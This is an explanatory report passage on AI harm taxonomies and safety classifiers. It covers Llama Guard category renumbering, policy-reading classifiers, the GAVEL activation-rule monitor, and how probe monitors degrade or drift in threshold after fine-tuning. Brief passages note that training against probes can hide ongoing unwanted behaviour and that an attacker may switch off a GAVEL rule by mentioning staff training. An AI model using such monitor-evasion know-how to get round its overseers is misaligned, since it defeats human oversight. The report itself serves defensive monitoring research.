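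Other people's mappings have gaps too. Open Security Architecture's *MITRE ATT&CK and SP 800-53* compares version 20 of ATT&CK with a mapping that links attack techniques to the US government's standard list of security controls. Of the 706 techniques and sub-techniques, the mapping links 466 to at least one control, marks 96 as having no applicable control, and omits 144. Marking the 96 explicitly is useful because a reader would otherwise take all 240 blanks to mean that no control helps.

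### A technique that came back

MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October introduce version 20, which restores a mobile phone technique last seen in version 11. The technique covers attackers who get victims to install a malicious app from outside an official app store, for instance through a link in a text message. Version 11 ended in October 2022, so the technique was out of use for almost four years.

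MITRE could easily restore the technique because it had never reused the number. MITRE's *Deliver Malicious Application via Other Means* (2018) still has the identifier T1476 and its original creation date, 17 October 2018. It is now at version 2.0, and "App" in its name has become "Application". A 2019 report that cites T1476 therefore leads to the right page again. Version 18 of ATT&CK had already brought back another mobile technique, last seen in version 6, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025).

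The statistics are harder to restore than the entry. Counts of incidents tagged T1476 will have a gap from late 2022 to late 2026, although people kept installing malicious apps from links during that time. AI developers who retire categories because new cases have stopped appearing should expect to need some of them again, and should keep their identifiers and examples.

Both 2026 releases also added techniques that involve AI. The most instructive is Generate Content, from version 19, which covers fake documents, personas and recordings used to deceive a target. Its definition applies whether the attacker writes the material by hand, buys it or produces it with an AI tool. Defining the category by what the attacker does keeps it from becoming harder to apply each year as more people write with AI, which would have happened to a category called "AI-generated phishing".

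### The MLCommons and Llama Guard categories

Lists of AI harms are much newer than lists of cyber threats, and their editors have kept poorer records. Two of the best-known lists are closely connected. MLCommons, an industry consortium, uses its list to test how safely chatbots respond. Meta uses a version of that list for Llama Guard, a family of language models that classify conversations as safe or unsafe and label the unsafe ones by category.

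Mattson (2024), in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, set out 13 hazard categories and tests for seven of them. *AILuminate* (2025), the paper on version 1.0, has 12, with elections now part of "specialized advice", alongside financial, health and legal advice. So a chatbot that gives voters the wrong polling date fails in the same category as one that recommends a dangerous dose of medicine. According to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025), version 1.1 kept the 12 categories and added French.

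Scores from the trial version would be hard to compare with later ones even if the categories had stayed the same. AIwire's *MLCommons Announces AI Safety v0.5 Proof of Concept* (2024) explains that most of its ratings were relative to the best public models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. When a better small model came out, an older chatbot could drop a grade even if its answers stayed the same. Only the top rating had an absolute standard. The trial also relied on Llama Guard to judge the answers, so replacing or updating it could change the scores too.

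Meta's first Llama Guard, from December 2023, had six categories of its own, including "violence and hate" and "guns and illegal weapons". Llama Guard 2, from April 2024, replaced them with 11 of MLCommons' 13 categories. Meta left out elections and defamation because a detector would need up-to-date facts to judge them. Violence and hate became separate categories, while drugs and firearms went into the broad category of non-violent crimes. That category also includes cyber crime, so a developer who relies on these labels can't count hacking requests separately from fraud or drug dealing.

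Llama Guard 3, in July 2024, added defamation and elections after all, and a new category for misuse of code interpreters, the tools with which a chatbot runs programs. Meta inserted defamation in fifth place and moved everything after it down by one. Llama Guard reports categories by number, so seven codes changed their meaning:

| Code | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Specialized advice | Defamation |
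| 6 | Privacy | Specialized advice |
| 7 | Intellectual property | Privacy |
| 8 | Indiscriminate weapons | Intellectual property |
| 9 | Hate | Indiscriminate weapons |
| 10 | Suicide and self-harm | Hate |
| 11 | Sexual content | Suicide and self-harm |

Meta's renumbering is worse than MITRE's change to TA0005, because old Defense Evasion records at least overlap with Stealth. Code 9 in a log from May 2024 means hate speech, but in a log from August it means chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A company that upgraded the model without updating its dashboard would have seen an alarming number of weapons cases. Meta could have avoided the problem by adding the new categories at the end of the list.

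Meta tested both its old and new detectors on the new categories. On its internal test set, the first Llama Guard got an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of about 0.67, compared with 0.92 for Llama Guard 2. Meta acknowledges in its model card that the older model did worse partly because it was trained for six categories and the test covered 11. The gap therefore reflects both a better detector and a different list of categories. Scoring both models on both lists would have separated the two effects.

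| List | Date | Categories | Main change | Published link to the previous version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLCommons v0.5 | April 2024 | 13 (7 tested) | First version | – |
| MLCommons v1.0 | December 2024 | 12 | Elections merged into specialized advice | No known crosswalk |
| MLCommons v1.1 | February 2025 | 12 | French added | Not needed, same categories |
| Llama Guard | December 2023 | 6 | First version | – |
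| Llama Guard 2 | April 2024 | 11 | New list based on MLCommons | No known crosswalk; old detector scored on the new list |
| Llama Guard 3 | July 2024 | 14 | Defamation, elections and code interpreter abuse added; codes renumbered | No known crosswalk |
| Llama Guard 4 | April 2025 | 14 | Same categories, now also for images | Not needed, same categories |

A crosswalk for lists this short would fit on one page. The lack of one has probably mattered little so far, because few people use these categories to track AI harms over several years. It will matter more as companies and regulators start to publish trends. Llama Guard also takes its list of categories as input with every request, so users can edit the list, and each user may end up with a different version.

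### Emotional reliance and mental health

Some harms were missing from these lists because of how the tests worked. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* explains that version 1.1 evaluates one question and one answer at a time, so it excludes hazards that need a longer context or repeated interactions. Unhealthy dependence on a chatbot, for example, can develop over months of conversations in which each answer looks kind and harmless.

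In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies such as psychosis and mania to its standard safety tests for new models, which already covered suicide and self-harm. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT had some 800 million weekly users at the time, so this came to more than a million people.

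OpenAI handled the addition of new categories better than most, because it also scored an older model. On difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, the GPT-5 version from August behaved as OpenAI wanted in 50% of cases and the October version in 97%. For mental health emergencies, the figures were 27% and 92%. Without the August figures, readers would have had no baseline, and the first published score for a new category would have seemed to measure the size of the problem.

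Still, the comparison somewhat favors the newer model, because OpenAI had trained it to follow the same written guidelines that the test used, while the August version came out before that work was finished. Clinicians who rated the responses also disagreed about what a good answer was, agreeing with one another in 71% to 77% of cases. A score of 97% from an automated grader therefore shows close agreement with OpenAI's definition of a good answer, which some of those clinicians would have defined differently.

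### Which risks a developer tracks

The categories that matter most for a model's release are in the safety frameworks that large AI developers publish. In its framework, each company lists a few severe risks and states what it will do if a model reaches a certain level of danger. If the company removes a category, it also removes the promise attached to that category.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 tracked four risks. The revision of April 2025 rearranged all but one of them:

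| Tracked in 2023 | After April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Still tracked |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Biological and chemical still tracked; nuclear and radiological moved to a research list |
| Model autonomy | AI self-improvement tracked; long-range autonomy and self-replication moved to the research list |
| Persuasion | Removed |

OpenAI gave five conditions for tracking a risk. The risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe and new compared with what people could already do, and its harm has to be either sudden or impossible to undo. Persuasion doesn't fit the last condition well, since propaganda usually works slowly and through many channels. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its rules on model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of influence operations.

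Critics thought the conditions left out too much. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on technology policy, told Fortune that persuasion could be extremely dangerous for particular people, such as children, or in authoritarian states. Her objection is to the threshold for severe harm, which OpenAI defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A risk that ruins lives one at a time may never reach that threshold in a way anyone can attribute to one model.

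OpenAI has the better argument about release decisions. A company can't sensibly hold back a model because of a danger it has no agreed way to measure. But that is a reason to move persuasion to the research list, where OpenAI put nuclear weapons and self-replication, not to drop the category altogether. Outsiders can't see whether a capability is growing once a company stops reporting it.

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its own, meaning the misuse of a model to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale in high-stakes situations. Anthropic's policy at that time had no threshold for persuasion because the company thought the capability was not yet well enough understood. It had no threshold for cyber attacks either, although it committed to keep assessing them, while OpenAI and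 Google DeepMind both tracked them formally. A statement that a model was "below the threshold in every tracked category" therefore covered different risks at each company.

The 2025 revision also made OpenAI's own earlier ratings hard to use. In 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o "medium" for persuasion, and that rating determined the model's overall risk level. The new framework dropped the persuasion category and kept only the "high" and "critical" levels. Model autonomy has successor categories, so someone could rerun the relevant tests on an old model to see where it would fall. Persuasion has no successor, so the only way to continue that series of ratings would be to keep running the 2024 tests on new models and publish the results outside the framework.

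## Can a category be redefined without retraining its detector?

When MITRE split Defense Evasion in two, security teams only had to change the tags on their detection rules. New tags aren't enough for a trained detector, because it learned to reproduce labels assigned under one version of the definition. Editing the definition later doesn't change what the detector flags.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 labelled cyber requests, 600 of which ask the model to search source code for vulnerabilities, and decides to allow such searches. Reviewers must find the 600, change their labels and retrain the detector. Raising the detector's threshold instead would also make it more lenient about ransomware.

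Researchers have tried three ways to redefine a category without retraining its classifier. They include the policy in the classifier's input with each request, have the classifier retrieve past decisions from a library that moderators can edit, or train it to detect narrower concepts and define the category as a rule that combines them.

### Classifiers that read the policy

Roblox, which runs an online gaming platform, has 25 safety categories, including some that few other companies would need, such as "paid random items" and "directing users off-platform". *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's classifier, Roblox Guard 1.0, an eight-billion-parameter language model meant to apply category lists it has never seen. Nandwana and colleagues trained it on more than 384,000 examples,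 some of them from three public safety datasets. They kept each dataset's own categories and definitions instead of translating all the labels into one list, so the model had to work with several taxonomies during training.

Their own test set is a weak check on whether this worked for rare categories. It has 2,872 examples, but seven categories have five or fewer, and one has a single example. With five examples, one mistake lowers the measured recall by 20 percentage points. They also tested the model on outside datasets with different taxonomies. High scores there are encouraging, but the taxonomies prohibit much of the same content, so a model could do well by recognising generally harmful text and making little use of the definitions.

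*SingGuard* (Ant Group, 2026) argues that a classifier trained under one policy learns to label content without using the policy, so a new policy in its prompt may have little effect. To prevent this, the team edited the rules and relabelled the same content under each edit. They added exemptions that made unsafe examples safe, and widened rules so that safe examples became unsafe. They also showed the model partial lists, single rules and reworded rules, so that it couldn't rely on a rule's title or position.

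SingGuard checks content against each active rule and names the one it breaks. In tests with changed rules, it was 74% accurate, compared with 65% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model. So even a classifier built for changing policies got about one decision in four wrong. Operators also have to be careful about omissions, because SingGuard may correctly label dangerous content safe under a policy that doesn't cover the danger.

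OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, also takes the developer's policy as input and reasons about it in writing before giving a verdict. With all such classifiers, including Llama Guard, changing the policy text redefines a category only to the extent that the verdict depends on that text.

### The same image under different rules

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this dependence directly in *PolicyShiftGuard*. Their test, PolicyShiftBench, has 2,000 cases built from 265 images and 28 policies, with each image appearing under seven or eight policies on average. For example, a medical education policy might allow a photograph of a naked body that a family policy blocks. Of the 265 images, 262 should be allowed under some policies and blocked under others.

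To label the cases, the researchers had three AI models describe each image by its attributes, such as "medical context" or "real weapon", without judging whether it was acceptable. They took a majority vote on each attribute and then applied the policies as computer rules, so an image's label changes only when the policy changes.

The Policy Shift Score uses pairs of cases with the same image and risk category but opposite correct answers. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both cases correctly. A model that blocks every image of a naked body would answer half of these cases correctly but score zero. Random guessing would score about 25.

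| Model | Accuracy (%) | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.6 | 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3 | 18.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 62.1 | 27.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1 | 72.1 |

Llama Guard 4 did far worse than random guessing because it almost always gave the same answer for both sides of a pair. The general models from OpenAI and Google did much better, though both companies have since released newer models. People who took the test were right 89% of the time, so a perfect match with the labels may not be a realistic goal.

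The model at the bottom of the table is Song and colleagues' own. They started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and trained it on matched pairs, with this penalty for each pair:

penalty = max(0, m − (s_block − s_allow))

Here s_block is the model's score for "unsafe" under the policy that blocks the image, s_allow is its score for "unsafe" under the policy that allows it, and m is a fixed margin. If the model ignores the policy, the two scores are equal and the penalty is m. The penalty is zero only when s_block is at least m higher than s_allow. Training on the additional examples gave an average F1 of 77 with this penalty and 59 without it.

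Even so, the model was more accurate on policy families used in its training (86.3%) than on new ones (69.9%). Gemini 3 Flash did better on the new families (78.3%) than on the families used in training (70.1%), so the new policies weren't simply harder. The trained model's drop was much smaller on matched pairs, from 73.8 to 70.4. Training can evidently teach a classifier to respond to the policy while leaving it influenced by the policies it was trained on.

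### Instructions or examples on Bluesky

PolicyShiftBench's policies are short and tidy, while those of a social network run to thousands of words. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, used Bluesky's real policy and 4,000 posts from the site, which team members labelled by hand. They compared two ways of explaining the policy to a general model, supplying either the written rules or ten past moderation decisions for each label.

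On 1,000 random posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5, had an F1 of 0.60 with instructions and 0.59 with examples. Bluesky's own system scored 0.22 because it caught only 12% of the harmful posts, though it made no false flags. The annotators found only about 27 harmful posts in this sample, so the gap between 0.60 and 0.59 isn't meaningful and the other gaps are rough estimates.

The models flagged far too many posts when given only a short definition of each label. Adding the policy's detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the flags and improved F1 by up to 25%. A developer who redefines a category should therefore expect to rewrite its exceptions and borderline cases too, because a new one-line definition doesn't cover them.

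Examples made Gemma 4, an open model, more than six times slower and roughly tripled the cost of the commercial models. They are also awkward to revise, because an editor can change a written rule immediately, but examples of the new rule don't exist until moderators have decided some cases under it. Examples taken from old decisions can also include mistakes. The annotators thought that 16% of the posts Bluesky had labelled broke none of its rules.

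Models built for safety work did poorly here. Llama Guard 4 reached an F1 of 0.24 on the random posts with Bluesky's policy in its prompt, up from 0.14 with its own categories. But the general model it was built from reached 0.44. Shieldstral, a newer safety model designed to follow whatever policy it receives, had an F1 of 0.13 and flagged 34% of the random posts, when fewer than 3% were harmful.

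When Majumdar and colleagues also asked two open models to cite the rules behind their decisions, each cited only about half of the policy's 177 rules. Some of the uncited rules may not have applied to any post in the sample, but an editor who changes one of them can't assume that the model's decisions will change to match. The study didn't test what happens when Bluesky revises its policy.

### Editing past decisions

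Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, did run an experiment with a revised policy. They work at Xiaohongshu, the Chinese company behind the social network RedNote, and their system, CaseLaw, decides each post by comparing it with earlier ones. It works in four steps:

1. A language model called NoteCap turns the post into a structured description, with its topic, its main claim, its style of expression and a few suspicious passages quoted word for word.
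2. A second model converts the description into a list of numbers, so that similar posts get similar numbers.
3. The system finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000.
4. Each of these cases votes for its own current label, provided it is similar enough to the new post. The label with the most votes wins, and if no case is similar enough, a person decides.

Suppose someone posts an explanation of divorce law, and the system finds nine cases in its library that are similar enough to count. Six are labeled "high risk" and three "safe", so the system classifies the post as high risk by majority. The company then exempts posts that only explain the law, and moderators relabel four of the six high-risk cases as safe. The next time someone posts the same text, the system classifies it as safe because seven of the nine cases now have that label, although neither model has changed.

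The experiment used 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women, which moderators had sorted into four levels of risk. Lu and colleagues then introduced four exemptions, for legal education, constructive advice, sadness without hostility, and factual discussion of one individual. These changed the labels of 10,000 posts. The figures are averages over the four risk levels:

| System | Precision / recall before (%) | Precision / recall after (%) |
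|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84.6 / 83.9 | 82.9 / 82.8 |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 77.2 / 76.6 | 65.1 / 65.6 |

CaseLaw lost less than two points after a fifth of the labels changed, which is impressive. The fine-tuned classifier, however, behaved much as if nobody had taught it the new labels. A classifier that was right 77% of the time under the old policy and kept applying it would be right on roughly 77% of the 80% of posts whose labels stayed the same. That comes to 62%, plus a few old mistakes that the new labels happened to make correct, and the actual figures are close to this. The fine-tuned classifier's decline therefore shows how much accuracy a detector loses when it isn't updated, and a retrained one might have done about as well as CaseLaw.

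CaseLaw still requires relabelling. If the changes were spread evenly, about 8,000 cases in the library needed new labels. The company finds candidates by searching for keywords and for posts similar to a few examples, which is quicker than rereading everything but can miss cases. CaseLaw does avoid the training run, and therefore the risk that retraining will change decisions unrelated to the revision.

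All four exemptions made the policy more lenient. Adding a category would be a harder test, because the library would have no cases with that label. CaseLaw's F1 was 64% with 1,000 cases in total and 84% with 40,000. When the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, recall for the worst label fell from 77% to 51%. In a category with few real cases, such as biological weapons, harmless neighbouring cases would outvote the real ones unless somebody wrote examples for the category.

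### Rules over smaller concepts

Both of these approaches work on content, and a text classifier takes much more compute to run than a probe on activations. In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) tried to make an activation monitor editable. They borrowed the idea from cybersecurity, where companies share detection rules that anyone can read and change.

They began by defining 23 "cognitive elements", which are small things a model might be doing or discussing. Some are instructions to a person, such as "click" or "provide information". Others are tasks ("create content"), behaviours ("threaten") or topics ("taxation", "personal information"). Only a few, such as hate speech, are categories of misuse in themselves.

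For each element, they generated 300 short example texts. One for "threaten" might read "You will regret this unless you pay me." They gave each text to the model they wanted to monitor, told it to think about the element while revising the text, and recorded its activations as it wrote. The texts can be reused for another model, but that model's activations have to be recorded separately.

A small neural network then learned to recognise the elements from these activations. The network gives 23 probabilities, one per element, for every token the monitored model produces. If an element's probability passes its threshold at any point in the conversation, the system marks that element as present. Several elements can be present at once.

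The last part is a list of rules that combine the elements with AND, OR and NOT. This is the rule for phishing, in which criminals send fake messages to steal information:

create content AND (click OR provide information OR personal information)

The rule for scams that impersonate a tax office is "threaten AND taxation". When a rule fires, a reviewer can see which elements triggered it and at which words, whereas an ordinary probe gives only a score.

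Rozenfeld and colleagues tested nine such categories on an open model, Mistral-7B, with dialogues written by GPT-4.1. GAVEL's average AUROC was 0.99. A comparison classifier trained on the misuse categories themselves had an AUROC of 0.97, but it wrongly flagged 35% of the harmless dialogues that resembled phishing, while GAVEL flagged almost none.

On ordinary conversations, however, GAVEL had a higher false positive rate than the direct classifier. On UltraChat, a collection of general chatbot conversations, GAVEL's rate was 8.8%, compared with 3% for the direct classifier. On DialogSum, which contains everyday dialogues, GAVEL's rate was 0.8% and the direct classifier's was zero.

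Some of GAVEL's false flags probably come from its rules. A newsletter that invites readers to click a link satisfies the phishing rule, and anything a chatbot writes about an election satisfies the rule for election propaganda. Even with precise concepts, a category can be imprecise if the rule that combines them is too loose. The high AUROC was also measured on test dialogues written by the same model that wrote the training texts. The system caught 76% of phishing requests from an outside dataset, using elements and rules that an automated tool had generated.

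GAVEL's one clear advantage over a text classifier was in detecting phishing dialogues padded with harmless chatter. GPT-4, given the same definitions, detected 98% of the plain phishing dialogues, slightly more than GAVEL. When the researchers added the chatter, GPT-4 detected only 55%, while GAVEL still detected 97%. GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one might do better on the padded dialogues.

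### A new rule or a new element

Suppose a developer using GAVEL decides that the phishing category is too broad, and that a message should count only if it deals with personal information and also asks the reader to do something. All the necessary elements exist, so the developer just writes a new rule:

create content AND personal information AND (click OR provide information)

The company's security team then asks for another change. The team sends mock phishing emails to staff as training, and wants the chatbot to help write them. A mock email contains the same elements as a real one, so no combination of the 23 existing elements can distinguish the two. The developer has to add an element, "authorised security test", and put "AND NOT authorised security test" at the end of the rule.

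| Invented conversation | Elements present | Original rule | After first change | After second change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake bank email with a link, asking for an account number | create content, click, personal information | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Concert newsletter with a link | create content, click | Flag | Allow | Allow |
| Article on protecting your passport number | create content, personal information | Flag | Allow | Allow |
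| Mock phishing email for staff training | create content, click, personal information, authorised security test (new) | Flag | Flag | Allow |

The first change takes a minute to write but still needs testing. With it, the detector stops flagging fake parcel notices meant only to get the victim to click. The new definition also requires three elements instead of two. If the detector finds each element 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will find all three in only 0.95³ ≈ 86% of cases.

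For the second change, the developer has to write a definition and about 300 example texts, collect activations and retrain the detector to recognise 24 elements. Because one network recognises them all, retraining can also alter its scores for the other 23, so the developer has to retest every rule. An attacker may also switch the rule off by mentioning staff training, since activations can show that a conversation is about an authorised test but not that anyone authorised it.

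Rozenfeld and colleagues offer a tool that uses language models to propose missing elements and write example texts for them. This reduces the work, but adding elements still requires new data and training.

### What each method leaves fixed

NeuralTrust described a change for Claude Opus 5 that allowed vulnerability searches in source code but not in compiled programs. That change would be easy in some of these systems and take a lot of work in others.

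If a classifier reads the policy as input, the developer can redefine a category by editing a sentence of the policy. The classifier's weights don't change, so any patterns it learned from earlier policies remain. To check whether the edit worked, the developer needs pairs of requests that differ only in whether the code is compiled, and needs to run each request under both the old and new wording. Accuracy on a mixed test set would be barely lower if the classifier ignored the change.

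In a case library, moderators would relabel the stored requests about source code. The format of the request descriptions is fixed, so this works only if the descriptions already record whether the code was compiled. Otherwise, requests about compiled and uncompiled code look alike, and relabelling one kind will also change decisions about the other. INHOPE's labels have the same limit.

GAVEL would need new elements because none of its 23 existing elements covers source code or compiled programs. A developer who expected to revise the cyber category often could have included such elements from the start, but would have had to guess which distinctions would matter later. Each extra element also needs its own examples and tests.

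For most revisions, a general model that reads a detailed policy looks like the best starting point, since it needs no new training and can use distinctions that nobody listed in advance. Its main drawback is the computation needed to read every conversation. A two-stage design like Anthropic's system for weapons questions might reduce this. In that system, a probe escalates about 5.5% of exchanges to a text classifier. If a policy-reading model replaced the classifier, it would have to read only those exchanges.

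Such a system could narrow a category without changing the probe. The probe would still pass along requests about source code, but the second model would now allow them. Widening a category may require changing the probe, because it may not pass along the newly prohibited requests, and the second model can't block requests it doesn't receive, whatever its instructions.

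## Does a monitor still work after its model or its traffic changes?

A system that uses a probe to select requests for a language model works only as long as the probe does. Developers compress and fine-tune models after release, and users start sending new kinds of text, but the probe's weights and threshold stay the same unless someone changes them.

### Compression and fine-tuning

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, ran the first systematic test of what routine updates do to probes. The test used two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and four kinds of monitor:

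- Harmfulness: harmful prompts against harmless ones.
- Privacy: text that contains personal information against text that doesn't.
- Refusal: unsafe requests against safe ones that sound unsafe, from a public test set called XSTest.
- High stakes: artificial prompts in which a lot depends on the answer, against matched prompts in which little does.

Duan trained linear probes on the original models, froze the probes, and then updated the models in twelve ways. Five of the updates were compression, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. The other seven were fine-tuning with LoRA, a low-compute method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights. Duan trained one set for general instruction following, one for refusal, and one for removing personal information, and tested each set as a separate add-on and merged into the model. For the seventh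 update, QLoRA, Duan trained the added weights on top of a compressed model.

Duan's study had 2,520 test cells, each a combination of one model, monitor, update, layer and training run. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of 0.05 or more as a large drop, and a probe with an AUROC below 0.70 as unusable.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit and 4-bit compression | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
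| Compression of weights only, by two other methods | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Compression of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA as an add-on | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA merged into the model | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Duan's explanation is that compression is designed to preserve a model's behaviour, which also leaves its activations nearly unchanged, while fine-tuning can change them.

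The 1,680 fine-tuning cells are weaker evidence than they look. They all come from eight training runs on two models, and merged and separate add-ons failed in almost exactly the same cells, as they should, since they change the model in the same way. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain a gap between about 2% and more than 43% that appeared in both models.

### Why AUROC understates the damage

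| Monitor | Median AUROC before | Median change in AUROC | Median change in recall at a 1% false positive rate | Large drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.848 | −0.089 | −7 points | 57% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10 points | 36% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | −12 points | 21% |
| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3 points | 8% |

The harmfulness monitor's AUROC fell very little, but at a 1% false positive rate it missed ten more of every hundred harmful prompts. The high-stakes monitor looked even better by AUROC, but it lost more recall than any other monitor.

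AUROC averages recall over all false positive rates, so recall at low false positive rates has little effect on it. If an update lowers recall by ten percentage points wherever the false positive rate is below 10%, and changes nothing above that, AUROC falls by only 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

The medians include the compression cells, which are a third of the total, so the typical loss after fine-tuning is probably larger. The recall figures are also rough because each test set had at most about 150 harmless examples, where a 1% false positive rate means one or two false flags.

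Duan suggests that privacy monitors degraded most because they detect a narrow detail of the text, and because some of the fine-tuning directly retrained how the model handles personal information. But the refusal monitor still worked even when the fine-tuning taught refusal, so retraining a behaviour doesn't necessarily break the monitor for it.

### A threshold that no longer fits

Recall measured "at a 1% false positive rate" applies only if the threshold still produces that rate, which it may not after a model update. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds so that probes flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced each model with a related public release and measured the rate again. The false positive rate at least doubled in ten of 18 tests and fell by more than 90% in one. AUROC never changed by more than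 0.006, so none of the 18 probes was stale by Duan's criteria.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose harmless prompts score 0 on average and attacks score 3, both in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 2.33. An update then shifts every score by the same amount:

| | False positive rate | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1% | 75% | 0.98 |
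| Every score rises by 1 | 9% | 95% | 0.98 |
| Every score falls by 1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.98 |

AUROC stays the same because it depends only on the order of the scores. In most of the real updates, most of the change in false positives came from a shift in the average and spread of the scores on harmless traffic.

When the developer of Mistral-7B, an open model, turned the base model into a chat model, the monitor's false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% and its recall rose from 40% to 79%. With the next version of the chat model, recall on another set of prompts fell from 74% to 37%. Users would soon complain about the extra false positives, but a developer could easily mistake the drop in flags for a fall in attacks.

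Fine-tuning for safety moved the threshold furthest. In Shire and Kim's own training runs on Mistral-7B, a short run on safety data raised the false positive rate at the worst layer to 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times after training on general instructions. They did only one run with each kind of data. They think safety training moves harmless prompts towards the side that the probe treats as harmful.

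A wrong threshold is easy to fix. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and chose a new threshold from the scores. This required no new labels and brought the average false positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine tests of their first group. Recall didn't always recover. On one set of prompts, the first Mistral update left recall at 63% after the fix, down from 71%, although AUROC had fallen only from 0.970 to 0.967.

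Studies differ on how much fine-tuning usually lowers a monitor's AUROC. Duan found a median loss of 0.037 for LoRA, while Shire and Kim found a median loss of about 0.009 across nine LoRA runs. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, fine-tuned two Qwen models to refuse requests, and Shire and Kim put the average losses in those models at 0.051 to 0.097 for ordinary probes. The three studies used different models, data and tasks, so nobody can yet say which of these explains the difference.

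### Did fine-tuning erase the signal or move it?

A stale probe is worth repairing only if the model's activations still contain the information it relied on. Duan trained new probes on the updated models in 42 cells, and these recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) similarly reports that newly trained probes for whether a statement is true made fewer errors on fine-tuned versions of the open model OLMo-3 than on the base model. So fine-tuning had mostly moved the signal to a different direction from the one the old probe used.

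Duan's repair moves the activations back. It needs a set of unlabelled prompts and both versions of the model:

1. Run the same prompts through the old and the updated model, and record both sets of activations.
2. Find the matrix A that best turns the updated activations into the old ones.
3. Apply A to every new request before the old probe reads it.

In the notation used earlier, with M′ for the updated model, the rule becomes

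flag x if h(A φ_M′(x)) > t

In the invented example, where the successor model swapped the second and third numbers, the matrix A would swap them back. The old probe would then again give the SQL injection request a score of 2 and the Equifax question a score of 0. The same matrix works for every probe on that layer, so adding categories doesn't require more matrices.

Duan tried this on 216 cells and reports repairing all 111 that needed it. The criterion was lenient, since a cell counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70. A probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.69 would pass at 0.71.

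Two of the monitors did far better than the criterion required. The best repaired privacy probes had an AUROC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates, and the harmfulness probes had 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951. Deliberately wrong matrices made the probes worse, so the improvement came from matching the two models. Duan gives no such figures for the other two monitors, which account for 33 of the 111 repairs.

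A bigger problem is that the criterion uses only AUROC. Shire and Kim tried the same kind of repair in 27 settings and checked the false positive rate at the old threshold. The rate was still wrong by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 settings when they fitted A in one common way, and in 13 when they used another that allows A only to rotate or reflect the activations. Their probes had kept their AUROC before the repair, so this didn't test whether the repair can rescue a badly damaged probe. But a developer who realigns a probe also has to choose its threshold again.

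There is therefore good evidence that label-free repair works, as measured by AUROC, in models of two and seven billion parameters after light fine-tuning. Nobody has shown that it restores recall at a fixed false positive rate in a model the size of Gemini or Claude. The evidence also does not establish that it works between separately trained models, which may organise the same information differently.

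Training a model against a fixed probe can also make the probe stale. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that this training moves the activations across the probe's boundary while the unwanted behaviour continues.

### Predicting which monitors will fail

A developer with hundreds of probes may not be able to retest all of them after every update. Duan therefore trained a model to predict each probe's loss from facts available beforehand, such as the kind of update, the layer, the probe's original accuracy, and how far apart the two classes were.

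The baseline for the learned predictor was a simple table of average losses, for example for each combination of update and layer. The table ranked the probes fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.58 to 0.64 between predicted and actual losses, while the learned predictor reached 0.67 to 0.72. A developer with time to retest only the riskiest 30% of cells would find up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops with the learned predictor than with the simpler methods.

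Duan set the threshold for success in advance, as an improvement of 0.05 in the correlation. The predictor met it for types of update and monitor it had not seen in training, but gained only 0.026 for an unseen model. A developer about to release a new model needs predictions for an unseen model, and two models are too few to learn them from.

### From base models to distilled ones

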